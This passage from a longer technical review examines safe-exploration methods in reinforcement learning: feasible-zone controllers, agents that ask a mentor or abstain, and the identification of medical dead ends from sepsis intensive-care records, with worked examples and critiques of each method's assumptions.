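Yang and colleagues describe this as a graph. Each possible outcome of each state-action pair is a dot, and a line joins two dots from different pairs if L allows both to be true. If there are N pairs, a complete candidate for the true dynamics is an N-clique, a set of N dots, one for each pair, that are all joined to one another. The controller can rule out an outcome exactly when it belongs to no N-clique. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-hard, as checking the rover's way home was, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the exact calculation is impractical. Their argument falls a little short of a proof because they do not show that the graphs produced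 by uncertain models include the hard cases.

Their practical algorithm removes an outcome if some other pair has no outcome compatible with it, and repeats this until nothing changes. If no pair has more than M possible outcomes, the running time grows at most in proportion to N³M³. The algorithm never removes an outcome that the exact method would keep, so it doesn't make the controller less safe. However, it can keep impossible outcomes. Suppose that three pairs have two false outcomes each, placed at the corners of a hexagon so that opposite corners belong to the same pair, and that only neighbouring corners are compatible. Each outcome has a compatible partner at both of the other pairs, so the algorithm keeps all six. But no three of them are all compatible with one another, so none can be part of the true dynamics. Keeping such outcomes may make the controller's safe region smaller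 than necessary.

### Three simulated tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three control tasks, each divided into a grid. In the first, the double integrator, the controller adjusts an object's speed and must keep its speed and position within limits. In the second, it applies a turning force to a pendulum whose angle and speed have limits. In the third, it steers a unicycle that moves at constant speed past a rectangular obstacle. The table compares the final zone with the largest one that a planner that knew the true dynamics would find.

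| Task and setting | Rounds | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, standard settings (L = 1.73) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator, L = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator, exact dynamics known for only one state-action pair | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, standard settings (L = 3.00) | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum, L = 4.00 | 1 | 8.55% |
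| Pendulum, initial sets of radius 4 instead of 3 | 6 | 10.10% |
| Unicycle | 10 | 95.78% |

The controller never broke a constraint. However, Yang and colleagues built every initial set for the double integrator around the true next state, so the model was well calibrated from the start. The results are therefore better evidence of how far the safe region can grow than of what happens when the model is wrong.

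Small differences in what the controller knows at the start can greatly change how much it learns. The true constant for the double integrator is 1.73. An estimate 10% too high only slowed the algorithm, but one 16% too high left it with about 1% of the possible zone. The size of the initial sets mattered much less in this task. With a radius of 10 instead of 2, the controller still found the whole zone, in 11 rounds.

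For the double integrator and the pendulum, the standard settings gave the controller the exact dynamics in a small region around the resting point. The unicycle's controller did not need this information. Its zone started at the edge of the grid farthest past the obstacle, where the unicycle was moving away from danger, and spread backwards. The pendulum's controller found only about half of the possible zone, either because no safe method could have found much more or because the shortcut kept too many false outcomes, and the experiment does not show which.

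The method would be slow on finer grids. Halving the grid spacing for the unicycle's three state variables and its action would multiply N by about 16 and the bound on the computing time by about 4,000, without counting the growth of the sets. Yang and colleagues suggest replacing the tables with neural networks, but they have not tested this.

### What the guarantee costs

Before the controller can learn anything, someone has to supply enough knowledge to give it a non-empty feasible zone. The controller must also be able to start each run from any state it chooses, because a feasible zone guarantees that it can continue safely, but not that it can come back, as the Mars rover had to. A crater that a rover could drive around in safely for ever but never leave would count as part of the zone. Without resets, a rover that entered it would learn nothing more about the rim.

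A guarantee against the worst case also takes no account of how unlikely that case is. Suppose the drift is 3 on one step in 1,000, at random, and otherwise lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The sets must still include a drift of 3, so the cart again has no feasible zone. Yet a cart that starts in the middle and always steers back towards it could leave the track within nine steps only if the drift were 3 on all nine, which has a probability of 10^−27.

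The most serious problem arises when the model is not well calibrated. Suppose a fan raises the drift to 3 everywhere above position 9. The designers' range of −3 to 3 is still correct, but the jump violates the assumption that L is 2. In the second round, the controller wrongly rules out the true outcome at position 10. When it runs the motor at −2 from there, the cart lands at 11.

Yang and colleagues point out that strict calibration is not always necessary, because the controller remains safe if the worst outcome in each set is at least as bad as the true one. This condition is hard to check without knowing the true outcome, and an error that makes the controller cautious in one place may make it unsafe in another. If the designers believed the drift was between 1.5 and 2 when it was really 1, the controller would be too careful at position 10, but at −10 it would allow a motor setting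 of −1.5, which takes the cart to −10.5.

They suggest choosing L by starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration gives a reasonable result, without going below the true value. But the designer does not know the true value, and a zone can grow just as well when L is too low. They also describe a statistical method that estimates L from the steepest changes in recorded data. Data from below position 9 would not show the fan's effect.

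### Earlier methods and their margins of error

Most earlier controllers of this kind used Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Given some measurements, it provides a best estimate at every input and a margin of error that widens farther from the data. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues used one to learn unknown dynamics in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). Their controller started with a policy that was safe near a resting point and collected data only where it could still recover. A simulated pendulum never fell over while the controller learned. The safety guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, because the true dynamics might lie outside the margins.

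In the same year, *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) described a supervisor for a quadrotor drone that was learning to fly up and down close to the ground. The supervisor overrode the learning program only when safety required a particular action. If unexpected measurements reduced confidence in the model, it stepped in sooner. Yang and colleagues' controller has no comparable check on whether its sets are still credible.

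These margins depend on knowing how irregular the unknown function can be, which is usually measured by its reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, studied related methods that tune a controller's settings by trying them on the real machine. They report that engineers currently have no reliable way to bound this norm from what they usually know about a machine. Most implementations also replace the theoretical margin with a rule of thumb, often twice the standard deviation, which removes the guarantee. In the paper's numerical experiments, both problems led to unsafe trials. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe propose relying instead on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement noise, because engineers can interpret these and sometimes derive them from physics. *Safe exploration in reproducing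 kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues, however, that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as difficult as estimating the norm.

Gaussian-process methods have since overcome some of the other limits. The method in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* needs no resets. It chooses plans that are safe under every possible version of the dynamics and lead somewhere informative under at least one of them. It learns from the new place if the vehicle gets there, and otherwise from the difference between where the vehicle was expected to go and where it ended up. With high probability, the method stays safe and finishes learning in finite time. It worked in simulated car racing and drone flight. It still assumes a known bound on the norm, and it cannot discover safe policies that are separated from the known ones by unsafe policies.

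Another approach is to give the controller a fallback for when it cannot show that an action is safe. The algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a cautious policy that the designers supply in advance. The paper's analysis explicitly allows for the cart's problem, in which the algorithm rejects safe actions because it has not yet learned enough.

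## An agent that asks a mentor or declines to act

A controller with an empty feasible zone cannot gather the data that would enlarge the zone, and a robot in front of two identical doors has no data. A mentor who knows the environment can help both by showing them what to do, one step at a time. The agent then does not need to know the dynamics in advance, but it needs a rule for when to ask, because always asking would keep it from becoming useful on its own and never asking would leave it guessing.

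Plaut and colleagues give such a rule and prove that it works in MDPs with irreversible errors. At each step the agent sees the current state and may ask a mentor, who shows the action they would take there. Nobody resets the agent, and it never observes a reward. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward over T steps, working alone from the same starting state, minus the agent's own. Because the two follow separate paths, an agent that falls down the lift shaft loses reward on every remaining step. The regret and the number of questions must both grow more slowly than T, so in a long enough run the agent does almost as well per step as the mentor and rarely asks.

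### Familiar and unfamiliar states

Suppose the delivery robot's landing is sometimes wet, and a sensor measures the moisture on a scale from 0 to 1. The mentor crosses when the moisture is below a cut-off and otherwise takes the detour. The robot knows that the cut-off is either 0.3 or 0.6, but not which.

The robot will rarely see exactly the same reading twice, so it has to apply the mentor's answers to states that are merely similar. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that allows this local generalization. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe in state s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action in s. For any two states s and s′,

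|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance between s and s′).

The left side is the difference between doing what the mentor would do here and copying what the mentor did in a similar state. If L is 1 and the mentor crossed at a reading of 0.200, then crossing at 0.201 raises the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points over whatever the mentor would do at 0.201. The controller that widens its feasible zone also relied on a limit L, but its designers had to supply the value. Here the agent only has to measure how far the current state is from earlier ones.

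At each step, the agent predicts the mentor's action and looks for an earlier state within distance ε of the current one where the mentor answered with that action. If it finds one, it takes the predicted action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, does what the mentor shows and stores the answer. It also asks on a small random share of steps and uses those answers to correct its predictions.

The agent compares the current state only with states where the mentor took the predicted action, which limits the harm a wrong belief can cause. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3, but the robot believes it is 0.6 and predicts "cross" at a reading of 0.45. The mentor has only ever crossed below 0.3, so the nearest crossing is at least 0.15 away, and the robot asks for help. It can act on its wrong belief only when the reading is just above 0.3, where local generalization makes crossing almost as safe as the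 detour.

### From predicting the mentor to collecting reward

The proof consists of three reductions. Each one shows that a solution to an easier problem also yields a solution to a harder one.

The first reduction lets the agent predict the mentor from few answers. Existing algorithms predict well if they receive the right answer after every step. Plaut and colleagues run such an algorithm on a random sample of steps, so that it receives the answer on each step with probability k/T. If the original algorithm makes at most R errors in k steps, the new one makes at most R × T/k errors in T steps on average. The robot with two possible cut-offs has R = 1, because a single error reveals the correct cut-off. Over a million steps, with k at about 31,600, it receives 3.2% of the answers, so it makes at most about 32 errors on average before an answer reveals an error.

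With the first reduction alone, any of those 32 errors could be fatal. The second reduction adds the familiarity test, which limits the extra danger from each error to Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.001, the robot's total extra danger over the million steps is at most 32 × 0.001, or about 3.2%. The test also makes the robot ask in some states where its prediction was right. Each of these questions adds a stored state more than ε away from all earlier ones with the same action. Because readings lie between 0 and 1, only about 1,000 such states can fit per action. In total, the robot asks on about 34,000 steps, or 3.4% of them.

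Small risks compound, as they did for the rover, so Plaut and colleagues require the total extra danger over the whole run to approach zero as T grows. The agent achieves this by choosing a smaller ε for a longer run.

The third reduction derives a reward guarantee from the safety guarantee without changing the algorithm. Avoiding catastrophe in one environment does not guarantee any reward, since a robot can avoid falling down the stairs by never leaving the depot. But the agent does not observe which outcomes count as catastrophes, so its behaviour cannot depend on how catastrophe is defined. The same run therefore satisfies the safety guarantee for every definition of catastrophe that is consistent with local generalization.

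We can use this freedom to choose a definition that involves the agent's progress. For any group of states, such as those in which the robot has delivered its parcel, and any later step t, we can score each action by the probability that the robot would be in that group at step t if the mentor took over immediately afterwards. The robot's shortfalls on this score add up to exactly the difference between the mentor's chance of being in the group at step t and the robot's. The guarantee limits that sum to 3.2%, so the robot makes its deliveries almost as often as the mentor, and a robot that stays in the depot does not meet the guarantee.

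This argument requires local generalization to hold for the transition dynamics, meaning that copying an action from a nearby state must lead to nearly the same next-state probabilities as the mentor's own choice. If the rewards also vary smoothly in this sense, the regret is at most T + 1 times the total extra danger. For the robot, this bound is about 3.2% of the highest possible reward.

### What the theorem requires

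Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state (1 for the moisture reading). The regret per step therefore shrinks as T to the power −1/(2n + 2). The table shows this factor without L or the other multipliers in the bound.

| Dimensions n | Factor after a million steps | Steps needed to bring the factor down to 0.1 |
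|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 10^6 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 10^22 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 10^102 |

At one step per second, the five-dimensional case takes almost 32,000 years to reach 0.1 because the mentor has to cover so many states. A grid with ten points along each dimension has ten points in one dimension and ten billion in ten dimensions. A smaller ε makes each error less dangerous but requires more questions, and Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) to balance the two. They report that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained the same exponent for an agent that learns without a mentor in an infinite environment where it can recover from every mistake. The slow rate is therefore not limited to settings with irreversible harm.

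The agent must also know a learnable class of policies that includes the mentor's. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that without a restriction on the mentor's policy, any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than the time horizon T is almost certain to cause catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor can avoid it with certainty. Local generalization alone does not prevent this.

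"Learnable" can mean that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of errors that an opponent who chooses the states can force on the best possible learner. This dimension is 1 for the two cut-offs. It would be infinite if the cut-off could be any number between 0 and 1, because the opponent could always pick a reading between the highest known "cross" and the lowest known "detour". The theorem also covers classes like this one if the states are somewhat random and the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of states on which the class's policies can produce every combination of answers, and it is 1 for a single cut-off. Randomness helps because, once the robot has narrowed down the cut-off, a random reading rarely falls in the remaining gap.

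In this second case, the bound contains an additional factor of log T, which is about 14 for a million steps. In two dimensions, with every other constant at 1, the bound for a run of that length exceeds the highest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs a lot of computation. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that the mentor's answers would not have to cover the whole space.

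### Doing better than the mentor

An agent that aims to match its mentor inherits the mentor's weaknesses. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that approaches the best possible reward even though its mentor is often a poor guide. The mentor must never take an action that loses long-term value, and must have some chance, however small, of taking the best action in each state.

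Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which specifies both the transition dynamics and how the mentor behaves. It draws one by Thompson sampling and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because this mentor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the mentor and learns from the result.

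Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, the landing is sound and the mentor crosses on 20% of visits. Under the other, crossing is ruinous and the mentor never does it. Whenever the robot draws the first hypothesis, it plans to cross, but crossing would be ruinous under the second, so it delegates to the mentor. If the mentor crosses even once, the robot knows that the landing is sound and can cross on every later visit, making it faster than the mentor. If the mentor takes the detour 14 times in a row, the probability of a sound landing falls to about 4%. A robot that discards hypotheses below 5% will then always take the detour. If the landing is sound, the robot has a 4.4% chance of making this mistake.

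Kosoy's agent can take an action in a state without having seen the mentor do so, as long as the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as more restricted, taking an action in a state only if it has already seen the mentor do so.

Discarding unlikely hypotheses reduces the number of questions the agent asks, but it can remove the true hypothesis, after which the agent may treat a ruinous action as safe. Kosoy's bound on the share of reward the agent loses accounts for this risk. When the discount factor makes the agent look 10,000 times further ahead, the bound becomes ten times smaller, and the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. But ten times as many hypotheses make the bound more than 30 times larger, and the guarantee covers only environments with finitely many states.

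Kosoy's earlier work on the same idea, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presents the mentor as a way to avoid both traps and "Bayesian paranoia". The dogmatic agent that always takes the detour is an extreme case of this paranoia. A mentor who crosses once while the agent watches would give it the evidence it cannot collect on its own.

### Asking in order to learn

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee as an alternative to asymptotically optimal agents. Mentee has beliefs about its environment and about how its mentor behaves. It calculates how much it expects these beliefs to change if the mentor takes control for a period, and the larger the expected change, the more likely it is to hand over control. The rest of the time, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

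Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing over control goes to zero. Mentee starts with limited uncertainty, so it can learn only a limited amount, but it would learn an infinite amount if that probability were above some fixed level on infinitely many occasions. For example, in a simple problem where each action has a fixed chance of a reward, the expected information from trying an action again is roughly inversely proportional to the number of earlier attempts. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee's prospects eventually become at least as good as the mentor's would be in the same situation.

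Mentee was tested in a simulated grid of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every step from then on. Dispensers at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor or any of three agents that explore for themselves, including Inq and the Thompson sampling agent. Those three agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

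This was a favourable test, because the set of policies that Mentee considered possible included the mentor's actual policy. The experiment and the theorems also leave a gap in Mentee's safety, because it asks the mentor when it has much to learn, whether or not it is in danger. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee can still destroy itself on an ordinary step if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. The theorem about its prospects, like asymptotic optimality, judges the agent only from its current position, whereas the regret that Plaut and colleagues use would also count an earlier fall into a trap.

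### Declining to act

An agent without a mentor may still be able to decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that already has a policy for its task. On each round, it receives an input and either commits (runs the policy) or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0 and no information about what committing would have given. The reward for committing is at most 1 and has no lower limit. The policy is known to be beneficial for one typical input, and its expected reward on any two inputs differs by at most L times the distance between them. An input's distance from the typical one therefore measures how unfamiliar it is.

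Their first negative result concerns agents that try the policy without checking how unfamiliar the input is. Suppose an input is at distance 1 with probability 1/2, at distance 2 with probability 1/4, at distance 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1/2 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward for trying the policy is 1 − L × distance, an agent that always tries it on the first round has infinite expected regret after one action. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first does not help, and neither does trying the policy only with some fixed probability.

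The second result shows that caution can also fail. Suppose every input in a run of T rounds is at distance T from the typical one. In one environment, committing always gives 1. In another, it gives 1 − L × distance, which here is 1 − LT. An agent that never commits loses T in the first environment, and an agent that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 in the second. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, these losses are 1,000 and 999. No input is close enough to the typical one for the agent to try the policy without risking a large loss, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. The robot in the corridor faced the same choice between missing Heaven and risking Hell.

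The positive result applies when the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The agent abstains on every input farther away than the natural logarithm of T. It divides the remaining region into small cells and commits in each cell until it can conclude from the data, with a margin for error, that the policy does harm there. It then abstains in that cell from then on. For a million rounds the limit is about 14, so with L = 1 a single action inside the region can lose at most about 14, which is small compared with a million rounds. Liaw and Plaut prove that this agent's regret grows more slowly than T. If the share of inputs beyond distance R falls as 1/R, the agent abstains on about 7% of inputs over a million rounds and 3.6% over a trillion.

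Inside its region, this agent acts until it has evidence of harm, so it has to cause some harm first. The region also grows with the length of the run, so an agent that will run for a trillion rounds accepts single losses of about 28. Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. But no number of deliveries can offset a harm state such as a crushed visitor. A designer who wants to avoid such states would have to set the region's limit from what is known about them, whatever the length of the run.

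### When the help fails

Both kinds of agent replace knowledge of the dynamics with assumptions about the mentor, the states and the option of doing nothing.

The mentor has to be right about danger. If the mentor has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe on each step, they have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without one, and an agent that matches the mentor has about the same chance. Kosoy's mentor must never make an irreversible mistake. In an earlier version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), Kosoy calls a similar requirement unrealistic for humans. An agent built to prevent catastrophes would need to handle some that its mentor could not have avoided.

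Bad advice can leave an agent worse off than no advice. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) tested Thompson sampling agents that learned from the data of unreliable experts. In the worst case, data from an expert who chose at random did not help. Agents that learned from an adversarial expert who was rarely truthful had higher regret than an agent with no data, because they came to believe they were in a different environment. An agent can sometimes learn to correct its experts. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a regret bound for an agent that does this while also learning which queries are worth making. The bound includes the errors the agent makes before it has learned the corrections, so it does not rule out a ruinous first error.

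A mentor could instead watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this where the mentor can recognise danger, because it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. However, they expect that in complex environments a mentor may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they are unfamiliar, so the mentor might not recognise the danger when the agent proposes one.

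Help also has to arrive in time. In the model of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor answers before the agent has to act. Suppose instead that the vehicle on the flood plain must choose between two identical-looking tracks, one safe and one ruinous, and that each minute of waiting carries a 5% risk of ruin. Guessing gives it a 50% chance of survival. Waiting is better if a correct answer comes within 13 minutes, when the vehicle still has a 51% chance of having survived, and worse if the answer takes longer. The mentor's workload also matters, since a thousand robots that each ask on 3.4% of steps would send their mentor an average of 34 questions per step. Liaw and Plaut give the cost of supervising every system as one reason to study agents without a mentor.

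Situations that the agent measures as similar must carry similar risks. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which normally carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, two very different cases would look similar in a description that recorded only the width. They reply that a better description would place the two cases far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the full description. But those distances must be exactly right, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains a major open problem. If the delivery robot's sensors do not register a raised edge, a landing that has one looks the same as a landing where the mentor crossed safely, so the robot crosses without asking. A smaller ε does not help, because the measured distance between the two landings is zero.

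Finally, abstaining must be harmless, and waiting on the flood plain is not. Suppose the vehicle could still drive through the stream, but floods lie outside the region where it relies on its driving policy. Under Liaw and Plaut's rule, it abstains and waits until the water sweeps it away. It would not discover the error, because the rule assigns abstaining a value of 0 in every state. Its designers could choose a different fallback, such as turning back at the first sign of water, but they would then have to know what turning back leads to in each state. Abstaining was supposed to make such knowledge of the dynamics unnecessary.

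## Sepsis records searched for patients who could not be saved

A hospital cannot let a program experiment with treatments on patients, and no mentor can show what would have saved someone who has already died. But it has records of thousands of earlier patients. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used such records to look for patients whom no treatment could have saved. A planner reaches that conclusion by computing a safety value of 0 from the true dynamics, but Fatemi and colleagues had only records of what doctors happened to do.

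The patients had sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Treatment can also make patients worse, which is one reason the researchers looked for treatments to avoid rather than the best one. Finding the best treatment requires knowing what every alternative would have led to, but it may be enough to advise against a treatment that similar patients often died after receiving it.

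### A dead end for a patient

Fatemi and colleagues define a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. In a rescue state, some course of treatment is certain to lead to recovery, but doctors still have to find it.

Their rule is that the likelier a treatment is to lead to a dead end, the less often doctors should choose it. Let P_D(s, a) be the probability that treatment a takes a patient in state s to a dead end, and F_D(s, a) the probability that the patient dies at the next step. A policy that chooses a with probability π(s, a) is secure if, for every λ between 0 and 1,

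P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ implies π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ.

If a treatment leads to death or a dead end 80% of the time, doctors should choose it at most 20% of the time.

Hospital records do not mark dead ends, so nobody can read P_D from them. The researchers therefore train a value function on deaths. It assigns a reward of −1 when a stay ends in death and 0 otherwise, with no discount. The best achievable total after giving treatment a, written Q_D(s, a), is minus the lowest probability of death that any later care can achieve. That probability has three parts:

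−Q_D = F_D + P_D + M_D, with every term taken at the same s and a.

M_D is the probability that the patient is still treatable after treatment a but later dies despite the best care. So 1 + Q_D(s, a) is the patient's highest chance of survival after a, which is a safety value with death as the harm state. Since M_D is never negative, any policy with π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a) is secure. In a dead end, Q_D is −1 for every treatment.

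Suppose a doctor can give a high or a moderate dose of a drug, and 10% of patients who remain treatable will die later even with the best care.

| Dose | Dies at the next step | Enters a dead end | Remains treatable | Lowest risk of death | Highest permitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 54% |
| Moderate | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.145 | 85.5% |

For the high dose, the risk is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46. Taken literally, the limits require the doctor to give the high dose to at least 14.5% of patients if these are the only options, although a planner with the same numbers would always give the moderate one. The rule comes from earlier work on agents that explore by trying actions at random, where it makes more sense to limit how often they try a dangerous one. In a dead end every limit is 0, so no policy satisfies the rule.

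For the hospital data, the researchers used thresholds instead. They also trained a second value function, Q_R(s, a), with a reward of +1 when a patient leaves intensive care alive, so its value is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If both functions were exact and every stay ended in death or recovery, Q_R would equal 1 + Q_D and one function would be enough. But separate neural networks estimate the two functions, and both estimates contain errors, so the program raises a flag only when both indicate danger.

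A treatment gets a red flag if Q_D is at most −0.25 and Q_R is at most 0.75. The thresholds for a yellow flag are looser, at −0.15 and 0.85. In the example, the high dose gets a red flag and the moderate dose just avoids a yellow one.

The program flags a state when the median value across all treatments crosses both thresholds. A red flag therefore means that most treatments look dangerous, which is much weaker than the definition of a dead end, where even the best treatment must fail. If 13 of 25 treatments have an estimated risk of 30% and the other 12 a risk of 5%, the state gets a red flag even though the patient has an estimated 95% chance of survival with any of those 12. Fatemi and colleagues used the median because the highest of 25 uncertain estimates is often too high, which is a sensible precaution.

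### What the 2021 study found

The data came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. The researchers selected 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. For each four-hour period, they had the treatment and 44 measurements, such as blood pressure and age. They divided doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) into five levels each, which gave 25 possible treatments. Another neural network condensed each patient's history into a state.

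They tested the method on 2,942 patients kept out of the training data, 282 of whom died. The table shows how often both networks agreed on a red flag.

| Time before the last record | States flagged, patients who died | States flagged, survivors | Treatments flagged, patients who died | Treatments flagged, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 24 hours | 10.6% | 0.1% | 12.2% | 0.6% |
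| 8 hours | 17.8% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 0.6% |
| 4 hours | 22.0% | 0.3% | 20.1% | 0.5% |

Red flags were rare among survivors and became more common among the other patients as death approached. Even four hours before the end, 78% of the patients who died had no red flag. Survivors greatly outnumbered those who died, so about one in nine of the patients red-flagged at that point survived.

The researchers also looked at 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag, about half of whom survived. Survivors and those who died had similar estimated risks and organ failure scores until the flag, and then diverged. Risk estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, at about the time doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. In both groups, the treatment given had a worse estimated value than the fifth-best of the 25 options. Fatemi and colleagues infer that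 better treatments were available and that the choice of treatment may have contributed to some patients reaching dead ends.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting how values were distributed among the test patients, so the error rates in the table are probably lower than they would be for new patients. They also added extra deaths to the training data because deaths were rare, so an estimate of −0.25 need not mean a 25% risk.

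### The 2023 version

Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023), in *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the method to give earlier warnings. They used a newer database from the same hospital and selected 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died, with hourly data and the same 25 treatment choices. Their networks estimate a distribution of outcomes instead of an average. The program then averages only the worst share α of that distribution. This average is called the conditional value at risk. They also added a training penalty that keeps the networks from overrating treatments that rarely appear in the records.

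The new version raised its first flag about 10 hours earlier on average than the 2021 method. It also better distinguished patients who died from those who survived, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.79 against 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

I doubt that this gain came from considering the worst cases. A stay ends in death or recovery, so its total reward is either −1 or 0, and an exact distribution is fully described by the probability of death p. The average over the worst fraction α of outcomes is then −p/α, or −1 if p is larger than α. With α = 0.1 and a threshold of −0.5, the program would flag every treatment with a risk of death of at least 5%, and the old method would flag the same treatments with a threshold of −0.05. The gain must therefore come from how the new networks learn. In line with this, the 2021 method scored 0.77 when Killian and colleagues added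 only the training penalty.

Lowering α flags more of the patients who die, but also more of the survivors. The table shows how many of the 1,237 test patients received a flag at any time during their stay.

| Method | Share of deaths missed | Share of survivors flagged | Flagged patients who survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 method, yellow thresholds | 59% | 11% | 118 of 186 |
| 2023 method, α = 1 | 42% | 16% | 175 of 272 |
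| 2023 method, α = 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 364 of 493 |
| 2023 method, α = 0.05 | 5% | 80% | 855 of 1,014 |

At every setting, most flagged patients recovered, so most of the flags were wrong if we read them as "this patient is in a dead end and cannot be saved". The flags may still have been useful warnings, since some of the survivors may have been close to death and recovered because doctors treated them well.

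### Patients whom nobody treated differently

A patient's death does not prove that they had reached a dead end, although recovery can rule one out. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), which builds a test problem from the same kind of records, notes that after a death one generally cannot determine which changes in care would have saved the patient.

Suppose 300 patients reach the same state, doctors give all of them treatment A, and all of them die. This is strong evidence that A saves fewer than about 1% of such patients. But treatment B might have saved none of them or 90% of them. The records would be identical either way, so no analysis of them can tell which is true, just as no learner can tell the doors in Heaven or Hell apart before opening one.

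The estimate for B then depends on how the network is initialised and how it generalises from other states. Fatemi and colleagues point out that if every value starts at −1, the method will infer a dead end wherever a treatment is missing from the data. The error resembles that of the controller whose feasible zone was empty because its model was too uncertain, but here a patient could be wrongly labelled as impossible to save.

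The treatments considered are also limited to doses of fluid and vasopressors, leaving out antibiotics and surgery. "Whatever treatments follow" can therefore mean at most "whatever doses of these two follow". Even these allow about 10^25 different courses over the 18 four-hour steps of a three-day stay. The value functions handle this by combining parts of different patients' records, which is valid only if the state includes everything relevant about the patient.

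### Doctors knew things that the records omit

A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient looks grey or hear from the family about an earlier illness. If such a factor affects both the treatment and the outcome but is missing from the data, a helpful drug can look dangerous.

Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but doctors can see that half are severely ill. A severely ill patient has a 50% risk of dying with the drug and 60% without it, and the others have a 10% risk either way. Doctors give the drug to 90 of the severely ill patients and 10 of the others. Of the 100 patients who receive it, 46 die. Of the 100 who don't, 15 die. In the records, the drug appears to triple the risk of death. With exact averages it would get a red flag, although it helps the severely ill and harms nobody.

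The same problem affects the finding that patients received worse treatments than the best available. Fatemi and colleagues argue that survivors and non-survivors did not differ inherently, because they were similar before the first flag, but this shows only that their recorded measurements were similar. Killian and colleagues are more careful and make no causal claims about any treatment.

The decision to stop treatment is probably the most important omission. The 2021 study counts a patient's last record as "death" if the patient did not survive, even if staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality* (2016) cites a French study in which 52% of patients who died in intensive care had treatment withheld or withdrawn. A network trained on deaths recorded this way partly learns to predict when people will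 decide to stop treatment. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* (2026) raises the same concern about predicting deaths after brain injuries.

Fatemi and colleagues regard chart notes as confirming that dead ends exist, and present notes from three patients who died. All three sets of notes discuss a move to comfort care, which aims to relieve suffering rather than prolong life. The notes show that staff and families lost hope, which is weaker evidence of a dead end than if every treatment had been tried and had failed.

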